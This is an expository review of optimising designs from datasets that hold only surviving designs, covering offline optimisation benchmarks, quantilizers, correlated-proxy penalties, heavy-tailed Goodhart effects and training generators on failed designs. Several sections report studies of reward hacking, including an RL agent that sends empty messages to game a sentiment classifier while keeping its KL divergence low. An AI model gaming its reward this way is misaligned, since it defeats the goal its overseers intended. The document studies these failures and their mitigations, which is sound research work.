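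The guarantee holds on average over repeated datasets and designs, not for each individual protein. It also depends on conditions that a survival filter can break. If no thin-legged chair survived, p(x) is zero for thin legs and the weight is undefined. If a load test removed the weak chairs, the surviving thin-legged chairs are stronger on average than new ones, so P(y | x) in the catalogue is wrong for new chairs. If an optimiser adds ballast to a deck, the relation between mass and passing the wind test changes. The fluorescent proteins avoid these problems because the laboratory measured dim variants as well as bright ones, and the sequence largely determines the brightness. Even then, a correct interval for brightness does not show whether the protein is toxic.

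### Methods for optimising from a fixed dataset

Offline optimisation is the search for better designs using only a fixed table of scored ones. Researchers often compare methods for it on a set of tasks called Design-Bench, and Qian and colleagues use five of these. Two are to change the bodies of simulated robots, Ant and D'Kitty, so that they move well. The other three are to find a material that superconducts at a high temperature, a DNA sequence of 8 letters that binds strongly to a protein, and a sequence of 10 letters that does the same. Each method proposes 128 designs, and only its best one counts. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches the worst design and 1 the best in a larger dataset that the methods don't see.

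The simplest method, gradient ascent, fits an ordinary surrogate and repeatedly changes a design in whatever direction raises the surrogate's prediction. This search can favour designs whose scores the surrogate overestimates. Training a conservative surrogate counters this directly by running a search on the surrogate and lowering its predictions for the designs the search reaches. A design outside the data then needs strong support from the recorded scores to be selected.

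Another approach is to train surrogates to rank designs instead of predicting their scores. If a surrogate overestimates the load every chair can bear by 40 kg, its predictions are poor but it still picks the right chair. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, measure how often a surrogate ranks a nearly optimal design below a worse one. Their method trains mainly on pairs that combine one of the best recorded designs with one from the rest, and penalises the surrogate unless it gives the better design a clearly higher score.

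They argue that ranking has a tighter theoretical guarantee than predicting scores, under certain conditions. A tighter upper bound on the error doesn't prove that the error itself is smaller, so their experiments are better evidence. Their method had an average rank of 1.6 among the seven methods in their main comparison. But ranking only reduces the harm from extrapolation. Their bound on the ranking error grows with the average distance between the nearly optimal designs and the recorded ones. In a test on a known mathematical function, with only the worst 60% of designs as training data, the measured error also rose as they included designs farther from the data.

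Qian and colleagues observe that a surrogate only needs to be accurate for the designs that the optimiser evaluates on its way to an answer. For the sensors, they prove that the method of adding the best sensor each time still has a guarantee if every value it looks up is within a fraction β of the truth. Fairly small errors can weaken this guarantee a lot. With ten sensors to place, it falls from 65% of the best value when β is zero to 59% when β is 1% and 30% when β is 10%.

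Their practical method, UGTL, builds paths through the recorded designs. Each path starts at a poor design and moves between similar designs, with scores generally rising. An ensemble of ten surrogates biases the path towards predicted improvement, but less strongly where the surrogates disagree. A generative model then learns from the half of the paths that improved most and extends them towards scores 30% to 50% higher than the best on record.

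| | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | DNA, 8 letters | DNA, 10 letters | Average rank of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best recorded design | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 | |
| Gradient ascent | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 | 12.0 |
| Conservative surrogate | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 | 10.3 |
| Earlier ranking method | 0.920 | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.977 | 0.655 | 4.8 |
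| UGTL | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.535 | 0.956 | 0.674 | 3.1 |

UGTL had the best average rank of the 25 methods, but these did not include Lyu and colleagues' new ranking method. In their own experiments on the same tasks, it scored higher than UGTL on three and lower on two, so it isn't clear which is better. Qian and colleagues say that their theory motivates UGTL but doesn't guarantee that it works. The theory requires accuracy along a path that nobody knows in advance, and UGTL can only imitate such paths using the recorded designs.

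The danger of using gradient ascent depends heavily on the task. On Ant, the best of its 128 designs scored less than half as much as a design already in the dataset. On the task with eight-letter DNA, it did slightly better than the conservative surrogate. There are only 65,536 DNA sequences of that length and the dataset contains 32,898 of them, so an optimiser can't go far from the data. Ant's robot body has 60 adjustable dimensions, so an optimiser can reach far more designs whose scores the learned model predicts badly.

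These results show progress in reducing errors in the recorded objective. They can't show whether a method satisfies a missing constraint, because the benchmark scores only that objective. It scores a superconductor on its critical temperature and a robot body on how well it moves, without checking whether anyone could manufacture the superconductor or whether the robot's joints would wear out quickly. A method could come first on all five tasks with designs that would fail every test the benchmark leaves out. The score also counts only the best of 128 designs, so it doesn't show how many of the others are bad, which matters to a company that has to build and test them.

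### Molecule generators and their scoring models

Drug researchers have argued about how much of this failure the search causes. Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, tested programs that generate molecules to score highly on a learned model of biological activity. They split the activity data for each drug target into two halves and trained the scoring model on one. They also trained two control models that the search did not use, one on the same half with a different random seed and the other on the second half.

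As the search continued, the scoring model's predictions rose further than those of the control models. A gap between two models trained on the same data suggests that the generator has found peculiarities of one fitted model. If the models were trained on different halves of the data, the gap can also come from peculiarities of the training data. Renz and colleagues concluded that generators can exploit both.

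In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin and colleagues (2022) reply that the problem lies in the predictive models, not the generators. They found that existing molecules, which no generator had produced, also tended to get lower scores from the control model when the first model scored them highly. When they used more suitable predictive models, the generated molecules scored well on both the first model and the control.

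In the chair example, a second surrogate with independent errors would, on average, give the winning unfamiliar chair a load of 166 kg instead of 247. The same gap would appear if someone sorted a fixed list of chairs and took the top one, because choosing the highest prediction also favours overestimates. Langevin and colleagues are therefore right that a gap alone doesn't show that a generator has done anything unusual. But their check on existing molecules measures how much the models disagree near the data. A generator that moves much further from the data could still find larger errors, so engineers need to repeat the comparison on the molecules it proposes.

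Agreement between the models is also limited evidence that a molecule would make a good drug. Two models trained on separate halves of the 1980s allergy data could both have rated terfenadine highly and been right about its effect on hay fever. They would not have predicted its effect on the heart, because the data and the objective left out channel blocking.

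## Whether staying close to past designs keeps their constraints

A furniture maker who distrusts an optimiser's strange chairs could ask it for the lightest chair that past makers might plausibly have built. A conservative surrogate already discourages strange designs, but only by lowering their predicted scores on the recorded objective. Staying close to old designs might also preserve the properties that unrecorded tests selected for, even if the maker doesn't know what those tests were. How well this works depends on how the maker measures closeness and on what the optimiser stays close to.

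### Drawing from the best part of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a rule of this kind, the quantilizer, for a workshop in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer ranks the options in a trusted base distribution by the stated objective and picks at random from the best fraction q. If the objective is lightness and q is 1%, it returns a random chair from the lightest 1% that the base distribution would produce, while an ordinary optimiser would return the lightest chair.

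Let D(x) be the probability of design x under the base distribution and Q(x) its probability under the quantilizer. The designs in the best fraction keep their relative proportions but now share all the probability, so each becomes 1/q times as likely as before. The other designs get none. Therefore Q(x) ≤ D(x)/q for every design. If c(x) is a cost that nobody stated, and it is never negative, then

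Σ Q(x)c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(x)c(x).

The expected cost is at most 1/q times its value under the base distribution. The proof assumes nothing else about c, so the bound holds even for tests that everyone has forgotten. For a pass-or-fail test, c is 1 for designs that fail and 0 for the rest, so the expected cost is the failure rate.

If 0.1% of chairs from the base distribution fail and q is 1%, at most 10% of the quantilizer's chairs fail. The rate reaches 10% only if every failing chair is among the lightest 1%, which could happen if chairs fail because they lack rails. If failure has nothing to do with weight, the rate stays at 0.1%.

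A learned prior fitted to survivors may be a much worse starting point. In the earlier deck example, rebuilt survivors passed only 72% of the time, so the base failure rate was 28%. With q at 10%, the limit on the quantilizer's failure rate is 280%, which rules out nothing. Setting q to 100% lowers the limit to 28%, but then the quantilizer only imitates the old decks. The limit is never below the base failure rate, so it can guarantee a low failure rate only when the base rate is already low.

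The limit on hidden harm also rises much faster than the score. If scores are normally distributed, the best 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the best 1% average 2.67 and the best 0.1% average 3.37. Each step adds less than one standard deviation but multiplies the limit by ten. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. That is true of the guarantee, but actual failures increase only if they are concentrated among the high scorers. The same post also objects to the amount of computation, since a 1% quantilizer must generate about 100 designs for each one it returns.

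A commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* suggests a simpler version, drawing N designs and taking the best. A design x can win only if it is drawn, which has probability at most N × D(x), so the expected hidden cost is at most N times that of a single draw.

Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee if we know only the average cost under the base distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the result and draws out a consequence that applies to design. Leg thickness varies continuously, so any exact chair has zero probability under the base distribution, and its hidden cost could be unlimited without affecting the average. An optimiser that returns the single chair with the best weighted sum of lightness and typicality therefore has no guarantee, even though it seems to balance the two.

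### Where the quantilizer's guarantee stops

The bound holds only if whatever the objective leaves out cannot make a design better. Carey shows that if the omitted part can also be a benefit of any size, large benefits can hide large harms in the base average, and plain imitation then has the best guarantee. A pass-or-fail test avoids this problem.

It also requires old and new designs with the same description to fail equally often. The decks that an optimiser made heavy with ballast break this condition, because their recorded weights could match the learned prior exactly while far more of them failed the wind test. No limit on the recorded descriptions can prevent this.

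MIRI reports that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games. A designer who chose the parts of a chair separately would have a similar problem. If each of three parts comes from the best 10% of its own distribution, some combinations become 1,000 times as likely as before, so one that used to occur once in a million chairs could occur once in a thousand. If the designer instead chose from the best 10% of whole chairs, no combination would become more than ten times as likely.

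Carey tested the method on three games with misleading objectives. One rewarded a car for staying far to the right when the real task was to reach a finish line, and another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, players could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey treated as implicitly forbidden. Programs that maximised the stated objective exploited it in all three games. Quantilizers trained on the best-scoring human games did better than those programs, but one clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game to which the guarantee applied. The pinball dataset had only 380 games, so the best 10% left 38 to learn from.

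### When the proxy is known to correlate with the goal

The quantilizer's bound uses no information about how the stated objective relates to the real goal. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the observation that people choose a proxy because it correlated with the goal in the situations they had in mind. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true goal is r > 0 over the behaviour of some base policy. Such a proxy may differ from the goal by any amount in situations the base policy rarely reaches. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and getting a worse result on the true goal than the base policy does.

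Their theory covers decisions made in many steps, but it also applies to designs chosen in one go. Write P for the proxy and R for the true goal, each scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base distribution. We can then split the proxy into two parts,

P = rR + √(1 − r²) E,

where E has the same mean and standard deviation and is uncorrelated with R. An optimiser can raise P by raising R, which people want, or by raising E, which they don't. How far it can raise E depends on how far its own distribution N(x) is from the base distribution, measured by the chi-squared divergence:

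χ² = Σ D(x) [N(x)/D(x) − 1]².

The average of any quantity with a standard deviation of 1 can shift by at most √χ². So if the optimiser raises the average proxy by g standard deviations, it raises the true goal by at least

[g − √((1 − r²)χ²)] / r

standard deviations, provided it never uses a design to which the base distribution gives zero probability.

If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2, the guaranteed improvement at a divergence of 4 is (2 − 0.6 × 2)/0.8, or 1.0. At a divergence of 25, the formula gives (2 − 0.6 × 5)/0.8, or −1.25, so no improvement is guaranteed. The guaranteed improvement falls to zero at a divergence of about 11.

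Those figures are optimistic. A quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 1/q − 1, so a divergence of 4 corresponds to drawing from the best 20%. If the proxy is normally distributed, the best 20% average only 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the guaranteed gain falls from 1.0 to 0.25. No choice of q guarantees more than about 0.3, even with a correlation of 0.8, which most engineers would consider good.

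### Experiments with correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues tried penalties of this kind on five tasks:

- In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the goal was short commutes. The unrestrained optimiser stopped its cars on the ramps so that traffic on the highway could go faster.
- In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns.
- In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy favoured saving money on insulin over the patient's health.
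- A language model received scores from a small preference model, with a larger one as the true goal.
- A robot had to water tomatoes but also earned proxy reward for standing where all the plants looked watered.

The table gives median true scores, in thousands for traffic and insulin. Higher is better.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
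| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true goal | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | | 8.54 |

The KL penalty, which uses another measure of divergence, was applied here only to the choice of action in each situation, while the chi-squared penalty was applied to the situations as well. (For the language model, penalizing actions alone is equivalent to penalizing both.) In the insulin task, a policy that gave slightly smaller doses each time stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. Similarly, an engineer who approves many small changes one by one could end up with an unfamiliar bridge.

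The chi-squared penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement over the base policy that came from training on the true goal in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. Each result uses the penalty strength that worked best for the true goal, and nobody could choose the strength that way in practice.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, raise that objection and propose a stricter method. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst true goal that still has correlation r with the proxy. In the notation above, the guaranteed improvement becomes

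rg − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − g²).

For the same proxy gain of 2 and correlation of 0.8, the new formula gives 1.6 instead of 1.0 at a divergence of 4, and −1.15 instead of −1.25 at 25. Both formulas reach zero at the same divergence, so the new one gives a larger guaranteed gain but doesn't let the optimiser move any further from the base distribution before that gain falls to zero.

On the same five tasks, Liu and colleagues' method had better worst-case scores than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and similar true scores. Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method still sometimes reached situations the base policy never did. It estimated the divergence with a neural network that had too little training, and more training reduced these visits. The visits matter because the correlation doesn't limit how bad a situation can be if the base policy never reaches it. Liu and colleagues left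 runs with such visits out of their worst-case scores and reported them separately, so the scores alone look somewhat too favourable.

One variant assumes that the true goal is a weighted sum of known features. It did best when this was true, but lost its advantage when the goal included features missing from training, such as the political damage from lockdowns. The general version's performance barely dropped. A furniture maker with a forgotten test would therefore do better not to assume that the recorded columns cover everything that matters.

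A more basic problem with a survival filter is that the catalogue can't show how lightness correlates with passing the load test. Every chair in it passed, so the result doesn't vary, and its correlation with lightness or anything else is undefined. If the maker found that lightness correlated at 0.8 with customers' ratings and used that number in the formula, the guarantee would cover ratings, not the load test. To measure the correlation with load-test results, the maker would have to build new chairs from the catalogue's descriptions and see which ones fail. The simulated tasks avoid this problem because their base policies produce bad results as well as good ones.

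### Rare designs with enormous scores

Developers of language models usually measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(N‖D) = Σ N(x) log(N(x)/D(x)).

After training a model to predict text, developers train it further to score highly on a learned model of human preferences, subtracting from the score a penalty proportional to the model's divergence from the original. Divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms, and a 1% quantilizer is 4.6 nats from its base distribution.

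KL divergence penalises raising the probability of rare designs much less than chi-squared divergence does. If an optimiser raises the probability of one design from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is 100. A limit on total variation distance, which counts only how much probability moves, can be weaker still. It could allow an optimiser to shift 1% of the probability to a design that the base distribution excludes completely, which would make the KL divergence infinite.

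*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when this leniency can become dangerous. It treats the proxy as the true value plus an error, and the danger arises when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose a simulation program overrates a design by more than t with probability 1/t². If an optimiser chooses designs overrated by more than 1,000 just 1% of the time, its average score rises by more than 10, while its divergence from the distribution of past designs is only 0.08 nats. If it instead chooses designs overrated by more than a million once in 100,000 times, the average score again rises by more than 10, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats. Nearly all its other designs are ordinary, so their average true quality hardly changes even though the average score looks excellent.

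Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed score, policies can reach arbitrarily high average scores with arbitrarily small KL divergence. This can't happen if the tail is light. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t), the same method would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however large t was. A chi-squared limit would also have prevented this in the heavy-tailed example, because the chi-squared divergence stays at about 100 in both cases.

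They reach a similar conclusion for a procedure that takes any design scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. Suppose a program misreads one chair in a thousand as extremely strong, whatever its real quality, and reads the rest correctly. In the top-scoring 10%, only 1% of the chairs are misread, and average quality is 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. In the top-scoring 1%, a tenth are misread, but average quality rises to 2.4. The top-scoring 0.1% consists entirely of misread chairs, so its average quality is no better than the base distribution's.

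To see whether real scores behave like this, Kwa and colleagues examined two preference models for language. The scores of 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, though the results for random strings of words were less clear. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores, and found that producing the best one 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of divergence but raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring for those two models, but an engineering simulation that occasionally divides by almost zero could behave very differently.

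Capping the score removes the danger. For example, the furniture maker could treat any predicted load above 300 kg as 300 kg. But a cap would not help with a missing test. Kwa and colleagues' result that true quality keeps improving as the penalty weakens assumes that errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. They doubt that errors are independent in practice, and independence seems especially unlikely when the objective omits a test, because the score is most wrong for the designs that fail it.

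### Staying close to a model of past makers

The guarantees so far start from a trusted distribution, such as the distribution of chairs that careful makers would build. In practice, people have only a model fitted to some of those chairs. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an optimiser can stay close to such a model while moving arbitrarily far from what the people the model imitates would do.

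Their simplest proof uses one yes-or-no choice. Suppose careful makers never build a chair without rails, but the learned prior gives such chairs a probability of one in a thousand, since no finite catalogue rules them out. The makers' divergence from the prior is 0.001 nats, an excellent fit. An optimiser that samples from the prior has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the makers, because it occasionally builds a chair they never would. An optimiser that gains from leaving out the rails can omit them every time, with a divergence from the prior of 6.9 nats.

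Training a better model on more data does not necessarily solve this. Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might have produced the demonstrations. The imitator first gives each n-bit program a weight of 2^(−n), which favours simple explanations, and then updates the weights as demonstrations arrive.

Suppose one program predicts the makers well and always fits rails. A second program is identical except for an added instruction to build whatever scores highest after the first order for a carbon-fibre chair. The two programs make the same predictions until that order arrives, so no number of wooden chairs can change their relative weights. If the instruction takes Δ extra bits, the second program has 2^(−Δ) times the first's weight. The same instruction can be added to every other program the imitator considers, so when the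 order comes, roughly 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on programs that build the highest-scoring chair.

Switching to that chair adds about Δ bits of divergence only once, no matter how many chairs the optimiser builds afterwards. If Δ is 20, that is about 14 nats. The instruction is short when the new event and the objective are simple to describe.

The number of demonstrations doesn't appear in this limit. More demonstrations help only when they include simple events that had never happened before, so that fewer such events remain. Cohen and colleagues prove that running out of them takes extraordinarily long. An optimiser for designs would meet such events often, because every first use of a material and every record span is one.

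No real model is such an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in Mistral's language model Mixtral. They had it continue a conversation between a teacher and a student, and trained an agent to write the teacher's part. An automatic classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), the agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

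The agent learned to send empty messages, because an empty message from the teacher tends to get an empty reply, which the classifier scores as a neutral 0.5. Starting this pattern used much of the allowance early in the conversation, but continuing it used very little, because a model gives another empty message a high probability after several in a row. With 20 nats, the agent also dropped the blank lines between messages to fit in more of them. In longer conversations with the same total allowance, empty messages were at least as frequent, even though the divergence per token was lower. Limiting the average divergence per token, or per part of a bridge, would therefore not prevent the problem.

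If the model gives an event a 1 in 22,000 chance of occurring in a conversation, making it certain takes about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues think real teachers fall silent like this less often, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the model of them. They inferred this without counting silent teachers in the training data.

| GPT-3.5's choice | Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | Mixtral against the 20-nat agent |
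|---|---|---|
| Better teacher | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 88.7% |
| More complex or unpredictable | Mixtral, 71.0% | Mixtral, 96.0% |

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an optimiser can produce a simple pattern with only a small divergence from the imitator, but not that the best-scoring behaviour is generally simple. One discarded run at 10 nats never learned to score well, and the harm in the others was that the teacher was rude. The supported part is still relevant to design, because a chair with no rails, no back and identical legs is also simple to describe, and a learned prior might well give it more probability than any maker would.

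Cohen and colleagues propose staying close to a pessimistic imitator instead. It keeps every explanation of the demonstrations that is still reasonably likely and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. Suppose three explanations put the chance of thin legs at 5%, 2% and zero, and makers otherwise use thick ones. The pessimistic imitator gives thin legs zero and thick legs 95%, and a person decides in the remaining 5% of cases. If one of the explanations is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the real makers do. A policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is therefore at least that close to the makers.

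The drawback of this guarantee is that the imitator does nothing but ask when the explanations differ about everything, and they differ most on unfamiliar designs. Earlier work by Cohen and others shows that the requests eventually become rare, but a company that uses an optimiser to find new designs would keep returning to the cases that cause them. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for realistic problems. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble of models as a possible step, but are reluctant to rely on one where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might omit the same possibility, as models fitted to the furniture maker's spreadsheet would certainly omit the glue.

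## Whether adding failed designs to the data restores the filter

A furniture maker whose catalogue lists only the 90 prototypes that passed the load test could add rows for the 210 that broke. People who want makers to record failures expect these rows to help a model find the boundary between passing and failing designs. How much the rows help depends on how well the model can find that boundary without them, which researchers have measured in cases with a known rule for passing that the model was not given.

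### Cuts that must not cross

In engineering, kirigami refers to sheets whose pattern of cuts determines how they stretch. *Generative models struggle with kirigami metamaterials* (Felsch and Slesarenko, 2024) uses a repeating pattern of 36 straight cuts in a 6-by-6 grid, so a list of 36 angles fully describes each design. The cuts must not cross, because a crossing concentrates stress and can detach part of the sheet.

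The researchers controlled the difficulty by limiting how far each cut could turn from a regular starting pattern. With turns of up to 20°, no cuts can cross. With turns of up to 60°, only about three random patterns in a million have no crossing. For each limit they generated 20,000 valid patterns, by repeatedly replacing every cut with a random one that crossed no other. They then trained four kinds of generative model on these patterns without mentioning the rule:

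- A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses each pattern into a few numbers and learns to rebuild it, with a penalty for the distance between the original and the copy.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a discriminator, which learns to tell generated patterns from real ones.
- A Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) measures instead how far the generated patterns would have to move to match the real ones.
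- A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into a pattern by removing the noise in small steps.

A model can reduce crossings just by learning which angles are common. Felsch and Slesarenko therefore compared the models with a baseline that draws each angle from the training data independently of the other angles. A model that produces fewer crossings than this baseline must have learned how neighbouring cuts depend on each other.

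| | Turns up to 20° | Turns up to 60° | Turns up to 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | Almost no crossings | Better than baseline | No better than baseline |
| WGAN | Under 0.1 per pattern | Better than baseline | No better, and unstable |
| GAN | Almost no crossings | Much better | Much better |
| Diffusion | Almost no crossings | Best, with 1.5 per pattern | Best, but still some |

At 60°, about one in four of the diffusion model's patterns had no crossing at all.

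The difference between the models seems to come from how they measure similarity. Turning two neighbouring cuts from 5° and 4° to the vertical to −5° and −3° is a tiny change in ordinary (Euclidean) distance, but the cuts cross on the way. To avoid crossing, they must take a long detour through positions such as 65° and −45°. The VAE and the WGAN rely on Euclidean distance between patterns, so they tend to blend patterns that should not be blended. The GAN compares whole distributions, and the diffusion model measures distance only between samples of noise.

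This problem is smaller at the 60° limit than at the 90° limit. For two neighbouring cuts, a straight path between two valid angle pairs runs into a crossing 3.5% of the time at 60° and 23.7% at 90°, even though slightly more angle pairs cross at 60° (18.7%, compared with 16.5%). This would explain why the VAE and the WGAN beat the baseline only at the 60° limit.

Felsch and Slesarenko use the term survivorship bias for a problem in their own field. Researchers who design such materials with generative models usually describe them so that all or nearly all combinations of numbers are valid. This builds the design rules into the description, so the models succeed, and the published successes misleadingly suggest that the models can learn those rules.

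The experiment gives some support to the view that surviving designs reflect unwritten constraints, since two of the models learned much of a rule they had not been given. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The 36 angles fully determine whether cuts cross, and the patterns were generated at random, so combinations were missing because they broke the rule and not because of a designer's habits. Even then, three in four of the best model's patterns broke the rule at 60°. Felsch and Slesarenko suspect that the models have trouble locating a sharp boundary because the data contain so few patterns whose cuts only just miss each other.

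### Bicycle frames that do not join up

In kirigami, two valid designs can look similar and have forbidden designs between them. A bad design can also closely resemble a good one. *Beyond Statistical Similarity* (Regenwetter, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) shows two bicycle frames that most distance measures would rank as the most similar pair among thousands. One frame has a disconnected part, so it bends more than a hundred times as far as the other under the same load.

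MIT's *To excel at engineering design, generative AI must learn to innovate* describes three models trained on thousands of frames, including commercial designs and hobbyists' one-offs. An ordinary GAN produced realistic frames, but none was significantly better than the existing ones, and some were a little heavier and weaker. A second model, which also aimed for high performance, found frames that were lighter and stronger than those in the dataset, but some of its frames had parts that overlapped or did not fit together. A third model, which aimed for performance and accounted for the design constraints, produced the best frames, and they were physically possible.

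The second model is the most relevant to optimisers. It was trained on the same frames as the others, but it still generated impossible ones once it was pushed to depart from those examples. The third model avoided this because its makers had added the constraints to its training objective, which required knowing what they were.

### What a comparison with failures adds

Failures can supply something that survivors alone cannot, which is a way to separate the test from the makers' habits. As before, let p₀(x) be how often makers propose a design with description x, s̄(x) the average pass rate of such designs, and Z the pass rate of all proposals. Survivors have the distribution p₀(x)s̄(x)/Z, and failures have the distribution p₀(x)(1 − s̄(x))/(1 − Z). Dividing the first by the second gives

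p(x | survived) / p(x | failed) = [s̄(x) / (1 − s̄(x))] × [(1 − Z) / Z].

Dividing the number of designs that passed by the number tried, for each kind of design, cancels the makers' habits, p₀(x). Suppose 9 of the 90 surviving chairs have thin legs. From the catalogue alone, the maker can't tell whether thin legs are weak or were rarely tried. If 84 of the 210 broken chairs also had thin legs, then 9 of 93 thin-legged chairs passed (about 10%), compared with 81 of 207 thick-legged ones (39%). The makers tried thin legs fairly often, but those chairs usually broke.

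Adding failed designs restores the filter only if they come from the same set of proposals as the survivors. If the maker borrowed the broken chairs from a rival who built only thin-legged ones, the ratio would partly reflect the rival's taste.

### Training a generator on failures

*Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data* (Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues, 2023) presents a GAN that estimates such ratios. It compares training on valid designs alone to learning to tell two classes apart from examples of only one. Failed designs are often easy to get in engineering research, because some teams create a dataset by generating many designs and discarding the invalid ones.

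The training repeats three steps:

1. The generator turns random numbers into a batch of designs.
2. The discriminator learns to sort designs into three classes: valid ones from the data, failed ones from the data, and generated ones. For each design x, it estimates the probability of each class. With equal numbers in each class, the ideal estimate for the valid class is p_valid(x) / [p_valid(x) + p_failed(x) + p_generated(x)].
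3. The generator changes its designs to raise the discriminator's estimate that they are valid.

An earlier method put failed and generated designs into a single class. Regenwetter and colleagues argue that this loses information, because the discriminator never separately learns the ratio of valid to failed designs.

A generator that learns from failures to avoid the boundary may also end up repeating a few safe designs. The researchers therefore added a penalty for similarity within a batch, −(1/B) log det S, where B is the number of designs and S is a table of their pairwise similarities. For two designs with similarity s on a scale from 0 to 1, the determinant is 1 − s². The penalty is 0.005 when s is 0.1 and about 2 when s is 0.99, and it grows without limit as s approaches 1.

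In the first two test problems, each design is a point on a plane. In one, the valid points form round clusters, each with a forbidden hole at its centre. In the other, the valid points are spread evenly around many circular holes. The table shows the share of generated points that broke the rule with the similarity penalty switched off.

| Valid examples | Failed examples | Clusters with holes | Even spread with holes |
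|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 10.7% | 6.0% |
| 16,000 | 0 | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 16,000 | 16,000 | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The paper's summary emphasises that one eighth as much data gave one sixth as many violations, which compares the second and third rows for the clusters. A thousand failures greatly reduced violations there, although sixteen times as many valid points had not reduced them at all. For the evenly spread points, the same comparison shows a smaller drop, from 3.3% to 2.3%, but 4,000 failures reduced violations much further.

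The gains were also smaller in the twelve engineering problems, whose constraints include published standards for concrete and pressure vessels. Both methods that used failures had significantly fewer violations than the ordinary GAN in eight of the twelve. These are some of the rates:

| Share of designs that broke a constraint | Valid designs only | Failures grouped with generated designs | Failures as a separate class |
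|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure vessel | 1.3% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Car impact | 4.8% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Heat exchanger | 5.4% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Bicycle frame | 4.8% | 2.9% | 5.5% |
| Ship hull | 94.0% | 93.5% | 92.1% |

The older method produced fewer violations overall, and the new method produced more varied designs. Neither worked well on ship hulls. The ordinary GAN was trained on about 30,000 valid hulls, but only 6% of the hulls it generated were valid. Adding failed designs to the training data raised that to 8% at best.

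Regenwetter and colleagues got the highest share of valid designs by using the same failures differently. They trained a separate classifier to recognise invalid designs, then had the generator keep producing designs until the classifier accepted one. They estimate that an ordinary generator would need 33 times as long as their model to produce one hull this way, and 222 times as long in a bad case. The classifier is also a surrogate for the test, so it is still unreliable on designs unlike those in the data.

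### Near misses and obvious failures

Failed designs that a model produced can be much more useful than artificial ones. In another experiment, the models had to draw load-bearing structures with no disconnected pieces. An ordinary GAN broke this rule in 32.8% of its drawings. The researchers first made failed examples by adding small floating patches to good structures. Trained with these, the new method broke the rule in 17.6% of its drawings and the older method in 28.2%. When the researchers instead used the ordinary GAN's own disconnected drawings as the failures, the rates fell to 14.8% and 15.5%.

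Regenwetter and colleagues had expected this, because the GAN's mistakes are closer to valid structures than the artificial ones. Similarly, a furniture maker would learn more from a chair that broke at 145 kg when the limit was 150 kg than from one that broke at 5 kg. The GAN's mistakes also show where that generator goes wrong, so a new generator or optimiser would probably need its own set of mistakes.

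Collecting the GAN's mistakes was easy because a program can check whether a drawing is connected. A program could also check the designs in the twelve engineering problems, since measuring the violations required computing them from the design. These experiments show that failures can help a model imitate a test that already exists. If the test has been forgotten, someone would have to find the old designs that failed it.

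### Reactions that did not work

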